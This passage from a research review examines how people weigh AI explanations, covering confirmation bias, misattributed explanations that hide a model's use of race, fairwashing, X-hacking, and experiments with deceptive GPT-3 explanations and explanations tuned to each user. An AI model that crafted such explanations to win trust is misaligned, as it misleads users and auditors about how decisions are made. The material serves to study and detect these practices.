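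The overall asymmetry is better established than the role of confidence. The extra effect of confirming explanations was 0.30 for confident beliefs and 0.11 for the others (standard errors 0.09 and 0.08), so the difference between the two could be due to chance. The definition of confirmation is also crude. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €50 and sees a SHAP value of €600 counts as confirmed, although the explanation shows she was far off. An expert who thinks it subtracts €50 and sees +€50 counts as contradicted.

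Explanations that conflicted with these experts' beliefs still changed those beliefs, so the experts were not only seeing what they expected. Some also applied what they had learned to a housing market where it may not have been valid. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values were about +€652 for a high share of Green voters and −€613 for a low share. The experts then priced a flat without any help in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. When the district had few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. With many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. The SHAP group's estimates were not significantly less accurate.

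Bauer and colleagues also expect explanations to make groups of users disagree more. If explanations occasionally show that being female counted against an applicant, recruiters who already think women are less productive may become more certain of this, while their colleagues ignore those explanations. The experiments did not test this prediction, but it would follow if people learn mainly from explanations they agree with.

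### Judging an explanation by one's own expectations

People may also judge an explanation by what they already believe. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this "explanation confirmation bias" and admit to it. While preparing their study, they thought highly of a saliency map if it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and were disappointed if it didn't.

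Pafla and colleagues had 136 participants check an AI system's answers to questions about short texts. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw saliency maps from one of two machine methods, others saw words that people had highlighted in an earlier study, and all of them believed the explanations came from the AI. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful. They also rated it better than the maps from Integrated Gradients, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people agree about which words should stand out in support of a correct answer, and give higher ratings to explanations that highlight those words.

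The results could equally mean that people liked any map that led them straight to the answer. Some participants saw a map that highlighted only the answer, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for human highlighting. The researchers did not ask participants beforehand which words they expected to see, so the study suggests explanation confirmation bias but does not measure it.

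Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable, regardless of its logic. For example, "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue that this bias can distort tests in which people use an explanation to predict a model's answer. If the model usually answers as a person would, participants can succeed by giving their own answer and ignoring the explanation.

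To remove this shortcut, they tested explanations on both a good reading-comprehension model and a deliberately bad one, which had learned to find the last word of the question and select the first place it appeared in the text. The 123 participants predicted the models' answers, with or without the ten most important words highlighted, and saw the model's actual answer after each attempt.

Without highlighting, people predicting the bad model's answers gave its answer only 16% of the time and the correct answer 48% of the time. Repeated feedback did not help them discover the model's simple rule. With highlighting from plain gradients, people predicted the bad model correctly 69% of the time, compared with 58% for Integrated Gradients. For the good model, Integrated Gradients did better, at 84% compared with 79% for plain gradients. A researcher who tested only the good model would therefore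 have recommended Integrated Gradients, even though it was worse at revealing how the bad model behaved.

The same results show that people can follow an explanation against their expectations. With plain gradients, those predicting the bad model gave the correct answer only 6% of the time, so they had largely stopped relying on their own reading of the text. But this was easier than giving up a belief about the world, because they could predict that the model would choose a wrong answer and still know the right one. The highlighting could also mark the very words that the model would select.

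### A study that found no extra confirmation bias

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether contradictory explanations let people pick the side they already favoured. In the first experiment, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. Most participants then saw an explanation and judged each claim again, while a control group saw no explanations. Content explanations covered the wording of the claim, and social explanations covered who had made it and where. One group saw a content and a social explanation that supported the same conclusion, and another saw a pair that contradicted each other.

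The researchers suspected confirmation bias because participants rated contradictory pairs as more useful than a single explanation, even though these pairs did not significantly improve accuracy over having no explanation. If participants were relying on whichever explanation supported their original judgement, they should have changed their minds less often than other groups and become more confident in that judgement. Participants in all groups tended to keep their original judgements, with no significant difference between groups. Confidence in unchanged judgements rose slightly with contradictory pairs and significantly more with pairs whose explanations agreed with each other.

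This is evidence against a special effect of contradictory explanations, but it provides little evidence on whether people favour explanations that match their beliefs. Gong and colleagues called a pair "misaligned" when its two halves disagreed with each other, whatever the reader thought. They did not compare readers whose view an explanation supported with readers whose view it opposed. The AI also gave participants no overall verdict to accept or reject.

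The group with agreeing pairs judged 85% of claims correctly, compared with 58% in the control group and 61% with contradictory pairs. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to change one's mind, unless the groups differed in accuracy at the start.

In the second experiment, 158 of the 231 participants saw two explanations one after the other, and some of them described how they had dealt with contradictions. One said the explanations had reinforced their initial belief that the claim was true. Another initially believed a claim but became less confident after considering the AI's point about the claim's emotional language. These comments show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is.

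### Agreement with the answer

In these studies, an AI's answer affected people's confidence much more than its reasons did. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and listened to a recommendation they believed came from an AI. Half the recommendations agreed with their choice. Participants then chose again.

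Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while disagreement lowered it by 0.09. Final decisions took 1.8 times as long after disagreement. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

Every recommendation came with two or three sentences connecting the diagnosis to the symptoms. The researchers wrote an explanation for each of the three options, so the reasons always supported the answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an AI agrees with someone's conclusion, but it can't show whether agreeing with their reasons has a separate effect.

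In experiments, professionals also trusted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. In a study by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI's recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their diagnosis. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their own judgement. Explanations had no effect on their trust. This suggests that without a no-explanation group, researchers may attribute an effect of the recommendations to the explanations.

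### When should agreement raise confidence?

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias. In their view, an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement. But even an unbiased person's loss and gain may differ if she can change her answer.

Suppose a participant gives her first diagnosis a 60% chance and each of the other two 20%. She thinks that the AI recommends the right diagnosis 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to

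(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

If it recommends one of the others, the chance of that diagnosis becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

She should switch, and she will be slightly more confident in her new diagnosis than she was in the old one. Another participant might think the AI is right only half the time and recommends each wrong diagnosis 25% of the time. Her confidence in her first diagnosis rises from 60% to 75% if the AI agrees with her and falls to 50% if it disagrees, which is still enough to keep that diagnosis.

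The real participants behaved much like these two. Those who switched became 0.24 points more confident, and those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, so the average change was close to zero. Confirmation bias may still have contributed, but a mixture of trusting and sceptical people could produce the same pattern without it. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers scripted the recommendations and did not score any diagnosis as correct.

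Agreement with an AI is weaker evidence of being right if the AI's output is not independent. Suppose a loan officer and a model are each right 80% of the time about whether an applicant will repay, and both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the model has learned to copy the officer's past decisions, errors included, the chance is still 80%. Research on human advice suggests that people overlook this difference. Yaniv and colleagues (2009), cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, found that people gain confidence from redundant opinions that agree but discount independent opinions that conflict.

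An experiment by Kappes and colleagues (2020), also cited in the self-diagnosis study, provides stronger evidence of bias. Participants bet on their judgements and could change the bet after seeing a partner's opinion. They took account of how strongly the partner held an opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed. Neither doubts about the partner's reliability nor the chance to switch answers easily explains this difference.

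Agreement from an AI can also reinforce a mistake. In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), when an AI gave the same wrong estimate of the percentage of tumour tissue as the pathologist had, this strengthened the pathologist's error, an effect the researchers call "false confirmation". The effect is harmful in the individual case, but whether the pathologist reasoned badly depends on how reliable the AI usually is.

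If an expert has good grounds for her beliefs, a model that relies on the same considerations is more likely to be sound, so an explanation that matches her reasoning can reasonably increase her trust in the model. This holds only if an unsound model would have been less likely to produce that explanation.

Bauer and colleagues use a stricter standard. They hold that a person who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs. This is correct if she already knows how reliable the explanations are, but if she doesn't, a surprising explanation is evidence that they are unreliable.

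Suppose an expert is 90% sure that balconies raise prices. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the explanations are informative, in which case they give the right direction 90% of the time. Otherwise they are no better than a coin toss. If an explanation agrees with her, the chance that they are informative rises to 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 26%. For an expert who is only 60% sure, the chance rises only to 54% or falls only to 46%. A confident expert can therefore have good reason to discount a conflicting explanation, while an unsure expert has much less reason to do so. Bauer and colleagues found this pattern, with a large asymmetry for confident beliefs and a small one for less confident beliefs.

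The calculation uses the expert's 90% confidence without checking whether it is justified. If she is wrong about balconies but equally sure, the same steps lead her to dismiss a correct explanation. Whether her response is reasonable then depends on how she became so confident, and an experiment that only compares beliefs before and after people see an explanation cannot show that.

### Rejecting sound advice

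People who discount unfamiliar reasons may also reject good recommendations. Much of a machine-learning model's value comes from finding patterns that experts have missed, and explanations of those patterns will often look wrong to the experts. Bauer and colleagues imagine a loan officer whose system relies on how applicants charge their smartphones. If charging habits do predict repayment, an officer who finds the idea absurd might overrule recommendations she would have followed without an explanation.

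The drop in the counsellors' confidence from 3.88 to 3.63 is the closest evidence from real work. It suggests that unfamiliar reasons cause doubt, although the researchers did not show that this doubt led counsellors to reject correct ratings. The data scientist in the study by Krishna and colleagues described the same reaction, and would have distrusted a loan decision because bankruptcy appeared to count the wrong way.

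In the investment game, Bauer and colleagues observed people rejecting sound advice. The model sometimes predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, because his other traits outweighed his competitiveness. Participants who saw only the prediction overruled it in 21.2% of these cases, compared with 46.5% for those who also saw the explanation, which showed a long negative bar for competitiveness. Participants in both groups made the correct decision almost exactly as often as they followed the model, so nearly all of these predictions were right.

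Here the explanation gave a reason that participants already believed, and it turned them against the model's prediction. The predicted repayment already included a deduction for competitiveness, so participants who marked the borrower down again counted it twice. Across all borrowers, 57.5% of decisions were correct with explanations and 63.1% with predictions alone. The explanation group also did worse in the final round, when nobody had help, with 56.5% correct against 62.7%.

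Doubt is useful when a system often makes mistakes. Among Pafla and colleagues' participants, those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (r = −0.38). The Integrated Gradients maps received the lowest helpfulness ratings, yet people who used them judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw human highlighting. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that unconvincing maps made people check the text more carefully. Checking was worthwhile because half the answers were wrong. The investors had no text to check and received no feedback that could have shown them when their doubts were misplaced.

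## How can an explanation credit acceptable features for a decision made on others?

The players in the investment game often overruled sound predictions after seeing the reasons for them. An explanation can also lead people to approve an unsound model, by attributing its decisions to features they find acceptable. *How do I fool you?*, a paper that Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani released in 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020, sets out when such an explanation is possible and tests whether people believe it.

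### What users expect of a model

Lakkaraju and Bastani sort a model's possible inputs by what users think of them. Desired features are those that users think a decision should rest on, which for bail might include whether the defendant has missed court dates before. Prohibited features, such as race, are those that users think the model must not use. Users are indifferent to the remaining features.

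The paper then assumes that users trust a model if its explanation includes the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, however. An explanation is misleading if it leads users to a different verdict from the one they would reach after seeing the model itself. The benchmark is therefore the users' own informed opinion of the model, not its accuracy or a separate measure of fairness.

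### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

The paper's simplest case has one desired feature, x₁, and one prohibited feature, x₂. Each person's x₁ comes from a standard normal distribution, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model predicts 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and otherwise predicts 0. According to the explanation, the model predicts 1 if x₁ is at least 0. For three illustrative people, the predictions are:

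| Person | x₁ | x₂ | Model (uses x₂) | Explanation (uses x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 1 |

As in the Shapley example, the two columns are duplicates, but here the model uses the prohibited one. The explanation includes the desired feature and omits the prohibited one, yet it matches the model for A, B and everyone else in the population, so its fidelity is 100%. The explanation and the model would disagree on C, but fidelity is measured only on the population, which has nobody like C. Users who follow the assumed rule will therefore trust a model that they would reject if they saw how it worked.

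The misattribution can do harm because a model that really used x₁ would treat everyone the same way as this one only while the two features stay identical. If a court adopts the model in a place where they diverge, its predictions will follow x₂, although users approved it believing that it used x₁. Many people also object to the use of race or sex in itself, whatever the outcomes. Martens and colleagues note that in many countries lenders may not legally use gender to assess credit risk. People who care mainly about outcomes should find a model based on x₁ no more reassuring than one based on x₂, since x₁ would be a perfect proxy for x₂.

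Real features are rarely identical, so the paper also proves a more general result. A misleading explanation can have high fidelity when the permitted features can reconstruct the prohibited ones well enough to reproduce the model's decisions. The proof also requires that some simple explanation closely matches the model, and that a model built without the prohibited features has a good explanation that doesn't use them.

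Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the original model in 1% of cases, and the best model without prohibited features disagrees with the original in 2%. If the second model can be explained just as faithfully without prohibited features, then by the theorem there is an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the original model in at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of cases. Users who are content with 95% fidelity would then trust the original model.

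Fidelity still provides some protection. If race changes many decisions in ways that no permitted feature can predict, every explanation that omits race will mispredict many of those decisions, which lowers its fidelity. The protection weakens as the data include more fields such as postcode, wages and housing, which each carry some information about race.

### The bail study

To find out how people respond to such explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. The researchers used court records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records contained 37 features and showed whether each defendant had fled or committed a new crime.

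The students first marked which features were relevant and which a model should omit. Race and gender stood out as features to omit, while the students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two most wanted features. It was right for 83% of the defendants in the test set.

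The model was a short list of rules, so the researchers could also show it to people directly. One rule classed Black men who did not pay rent as risky, and none of the rules for Black defendants considered their criminal record. For all other defendants, the rules relied on previous felonies and convictions. The most favourable explanation of this model instead had separate rules for felonies and misdemeanours. For example, it classed people charged with a felony as risky if they had missed court before and had at least one previous arrest.

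For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations, together with its fidelity. They had told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each student then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and why.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
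|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither kind | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation that named race and gender led nearly everyone who saw it not to trust the model, just as the model's own rules did, so it served its purpose in that group. The other two explanations led most of the students who saw them to trust the same model. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

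These results support only part of the paper's assumption about users. Of those who saw the explanation with neither the desired features nor race or gender, 70% trusted the model, so most of them did not need to see the desired features. Most students seem to have trusted the model unless race or gender appeared. The warning about correlation did not prevent this, and because every group received it, the study cannot show whether it helped at all.

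The differences in fidelity are too small to explain the differences in trust, but an average can hide where an explanation fails. At 98.2% fidelity, the favourable explanation disagreed with the model on about 140 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test set. The figure does not show who they were. If most were Black, the explanation would be least accurate for the people the racial rules affected.

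### Small groups and a large difference

The paper does not give the size of each group, but the percentages suggest about ten people in each. The 9.1% would be one person out of 11, and the 88% seven out of eight or eight out of nine. With groups this small, the true share who would trust the model after the favourable explanation could be anywhere from about half to nearly everyone. The paper's headline figure, that this explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is therefore very imprecise.

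Chance is still unlikely to explain the main contrast. Suppose one out of 11 students trusted the model after seeing it, and eight out of nine after seeing the favourable explanation. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, then gives a p-value of about 0.001. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that naming desired features increases trust further.

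It is less clear how far the result applies outside the study. The participants were students, and their yes-or-no answers did not affect any defendant. The answers also measure trust, not reliance. The students had earlier named the features that a model should omit, which may have primed them to look for race and gender. The model's use of race was also unusually blatant. If race had only slightly changed a score, more of those who saw the model might have accepted it.

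None of the students saw an explanation of a sound model, so the study also cannot show whether they were too credulous. If most explanations that omit race come from models that don't use it, trusting this one was reasonable, though mistaken. The result shows that an explanation can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject, which is worrying even if they reasoned well.

The six remaining students could ask for further explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one (16.7%) trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but the low number makes sense because the software gave truthful answers about race. An organisation that wanted to hide its model's use of race would have no reason to provide such software. Even with truthful answers available, users can miss a prohibited feature if they don't think to ask about it.

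### Who gains from a misattributed explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation may have a reason to mislead. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to do well, so both benefit from a helpful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may not want to explain the refusal accurately, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge it as discriminatory. The bank also usually decides how to produce the explanation.

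Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial contexts. This may be too sweeping, because a bank may want to know whether its own model discriminates, if only to avoid a lawsuit, and it can use explanations to find out even if it would rather not share them. Research cited in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) suggests that loan applicants also benefit from having more than one explanation to choose from.

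Goethals and colleagues are mainly concerned with providers who choose the explanation that suits them. Avoiding liability is an obvious motive. A carmaker could blame an accident on the road or the driver. In a similar example from Martens and colleagues, the explanation leaves out the car's delayed braking. A provider might also want to promote a belief. If a model predicts how well immigrants will integrate, a group that wants stricter entry rules could publicise the importance of language skills in the model and not mention government support.

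Other providers might want to make money. An employer could tell rejected applicants that they needed to know Python and show them an advertisement for a course. An online platform could exploit confirmation bias by giving each user whichever explanation fits their politics, to keep them satisfied and using the site. Different groups would then receive different explanations for the same prediction.

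These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what providers could gain but not how often they do it. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, similarly warns that lenders can choose credit explanations that shift responsibility to borrowers, stress factors that borrowers supposedly control but cannot change in practice, or hide discrimination by proxy.

One of these practices is fairwashing, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define in *Fairwashing* as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that it will be difficult to detect in practice.

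A selective counterfactual is one that a provider picks because it hides something a better one would reveal. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who learns that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being male would have been enough.

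X-hacking means searching among models of similar accuracy for one whose explanation supports a chosen conclusion. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named it after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a significant result.

These practices mislead in different ways. A fairwashed explanation can be false about the model, whereas the statement to Alice is true, and she gets the loan when she reapplies two years later with a higher income. But she has lost two years and the chance to complain about discrimination. After X-hacking, the explanation may accurately describe the model the analyst chose. It misleads people who take it as a finding about the world, because other models of similar accuracy would have supported a different conclusion.

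That choice is not available for every dataset. Sharma and colleagues looked for models that were more accurate than a standard model but did not rank that model's most important feature in their top three. In about a third of 23 datasets, the researchers found no such model in the time available. In roughly another third, almost every more accurate model had different top features.

### Misattribution without intent

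An explanation can credit the wrong features without anyone intending it. A program that searches for a simple rule with high fidelity does not favor the feature the model uses over another that predicts the decisions equally well. If income and postcode are closely correlated, which one appears in the rule may depend on small chance variations in the data. Shapley values can also misattribute a decision because of how they are defined, as the conditional version did with duplicate columns.

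A choice meant to help applicants can have the same effect. Applicants cannot change their age or ethnic background, so a developer may leave these out of counterfactual explanations to give people advice they can use. Goethals and colleagues point out that explanations without sensitive features will never reveal discrimination based on them. The developer may see many explanations about income and savings and conclude that the model is fair.

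People's preferences also affect which explanations they accept. Some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues chose between explanations by intuition. If a model uses a prohibited feature, an honest analyst who chooses this way may discard the accurate explanation because it looks wrong. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that automated tools for building models make it easy to obtain a desirable explanation "deliberately or not". According to DFKI's *ICML 2025* (2025), a press release from the German research centre where most of the team works, this automation also makes it hard to trace how modelling decisions were made.

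Misattribution can also happen after the software has produced its explanation. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes fieldwork at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI system made all the loan decisions, which loan officers could not override but had to justify to customers. The system gave them a few bullet points for each rejection, which many officers struggled to understand. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

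Many officers did not want to admit that they were confused, because customers expected them to be experts. They instead cited familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds due to inflation, even when the system had not used those reasons. The officers were protecting their professional standing and did not appear to be hiding discrimination, but the result for customers was the same as if software had given them a misattributed explanation.

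The customers did not always believe it. Some noticed that the reasons did not match their finances or that the officer became unsure when they asked questions, and some moved to another bank. The article does not say how many. Unlike the law students in the bail study, these customers could check the reason against what they knew about their own finances.

### When people would rather not know

Even if an accurate explanation is available, people who profit from a model may not want to see it. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 of them. They were recruited online and were not professional lenders, but they decided on real $10,000 loans for unemployed applicants who needed money for living expenses.

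The AI rated one applicant in each pair as less than 10% likely to default and the other as more than 90% likely. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both. Many could also choose whether to see an explanation of the ratings before deciding. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

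Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the ratings. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender.

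Chan also tested whether these participants just disliked extra reading. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the study's preregistered plan, included a version that replaced the applicants' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared when participants saw such arbitrary details, and it also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial. Participants who stood to gain from repayment seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular.

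When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally, a relative increase of 40.6%. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants still did not override the AI.

Chan's experiment demonstrates a motive for misattribution but not misattribution itself, because participants could skip an explanation but could not replace it with a more comfortable one. The motive matters because staff who would rather not learn about discrimination are unlikely to question an explanation that mentions only income. They may still be penalized for not asking. Participants could reduce the earnings of people who had accepted a biased recommendation for profit, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

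Money cannot be the only reason people avoid explanations, because, judging by the figures, about 45% of participants with a fixed bonus skipped them too. A second experiment, which removed the conflict between fairness and profit, suggests that people also fail to see when an explanation would be useful. Participants had to predict whether a borrower would repay. The AI had rated the loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason.

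Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the high rating, they now had reason to discount that rating. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment guided participants through this reasoning step by step.

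## Do misleading explanations always win people's trust?

Misleading explanations don't always win people's trust. In the bail study, an explanation that left out race led most students to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. Some later experiments also found that misleading or empty explanations swayed people, but others found little or no effect. The results are hard to compare because the experiments used different controls. A misleading explanation might persuade people more than an honest one, more than an empty one or more than no explanation at all, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

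### Explanations for wrong answers

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) tested explanations that supported a false label. Participants saw 25 film reviews, each with a positive or negative label and highlighting on the words that supported it. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the model's label and highlighted words that supported the new label. In one example, the reviewer enjoyed the film and praised its comical touches and serious drama, but complained that one actor was badly miscast. A reader looking for support for either label could have found some in that review.

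Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct. The researchers recruited 200 people on an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed answers from 140, excluding those who rushed or always gave the same answer. Average agreement was 3.74 for the model's own labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small given that most of the reversed labels were probably wrong, since the model classified 87% of reviews correctly.

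This does not show that the highlighting persuaded anyone, because every participant saw highlighting. People who saw the reversed labels alone might have agreed with them just as often. The two averages would also have been similar if participants had skimmed the reviews and assumed the labels were right.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts given with and without explanations. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each headline, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

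A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a supporting explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the paper reports that explanations lowered belief by 0.72 points beyond the effect of the wrong verdict. The explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more convincing, although for false headlines the verdict itself had more than twice as much effect. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3 and may write more persuasive explanations.

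Unlike the explanations in the bail study, these argued for a false claim about the world but did not misreport how a model had reached its verdict. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can fall for a bad argument from an AI, but it is not evidence that they fall for misattribution.

The paper also concludes that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, that is, committed to it before collecting the data. The comparison also measures how far ratings moved in either direction, which may favour deception. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can go up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. If most people initially leaned the right way, deceptive explanations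 had more room to change their ratings, even if they were no better argued.

Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be a reason, but they did not test what participants actually knew.

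*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that more than 200 participants trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations.

### The same answer with different reasons

An explanation can also change people's decisions while the AI's answer stays the same. Li and Yin (2024) tested this with nearly 1,200 people in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Each participant made 15 decisions in one of four tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was biased, or judging whether a text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer each time. Some participants saw ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations, while others saw explanations that the researchers had adjusted to turn decisions against a particular group, such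 as women in the income task and Black defendants in the reoffending task.

The adjusted explanations made people's decisions less fair. In the income and reoffending tasks, they significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as defendants whom participants wrongly expected to reoffend. In the biased-text task, they widened the gap in false negatives, biased texts that participants judged unbiased. The evidence was weaker for toxic texts (p < 0.1). Participants' ratings of the adjusted and ordinary explanations, including ratings of transparency and usefulness, did not differ significantly.

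Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal in the adjusted explanations. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the questionnaire collected ratings but had no question about whether anything seemed wrong. The similar ratings show that the adjusted explanations seemed as acceptable as ordinary ones, but people might have noticed a difference if they had seen both.

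The researchers also adjusted explanations to encourage correct decisions, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. It did not improve when people judged toxic texts, a task where those with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) analysed a system that biased its explanations for the same purpose. This helped users who readily followed its hints, but some who distrusted the AI chose the opposite of what it suggested.

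Li and Yin adjusted explanations according to how people in general respond. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, matched them to each participant's own criteria. The researchers inferred these criteria from decisions that the 167 participants first made without help. Participants then made 50 more decisions, each time giving an initial answer, seeing the AI's advice and explanation, and giving a final answer. The advice was always the AI's own, but the explanations varied in five steps from the AI's criteria to the participant's.

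Unlike the study of job counsellors, this experiment could separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, because it changed the explanations and kept the advice the same. It also compared each person's responses to explanations that matched their own criteria with their responses to ones that didn't. When participants predicted incomes, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once the explanation was at least three-quarters of the way to their own criteria. When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, agreement rose even at one-quarter of the way. When they predicted reoffending, agreement did not change significantly, but their trust and satisfaction rose.

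The fully matched explanations presented the participant's criteria as the reasons for the AI's decision, when the AI had actually used its own. They also appealed to what the participant already believed. More agreement with the AI is not always harmful, since its advice may be right, but participants who agreed because they recognised their own criteria had no better evidence that the advice was right.

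Yang and colleagues also found that matching made participants more alike in how easily the advice swayed them. After learning of the adjustments, 71.8% of participants objected to their use in high-stakes settings, and 95.2% said disclosure was necessary there. Participants were more accepting of adjustments in subjective tasks such as dating, but still expected to be told.

An explanation that doesn't match human reasoning can make people trust a system too little. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Even providers of sound systems therefore have a reason to make explanations look familiar.

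### Explanations with no content

Some explanations seem to work without giving any real reason. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone at a photocopier.

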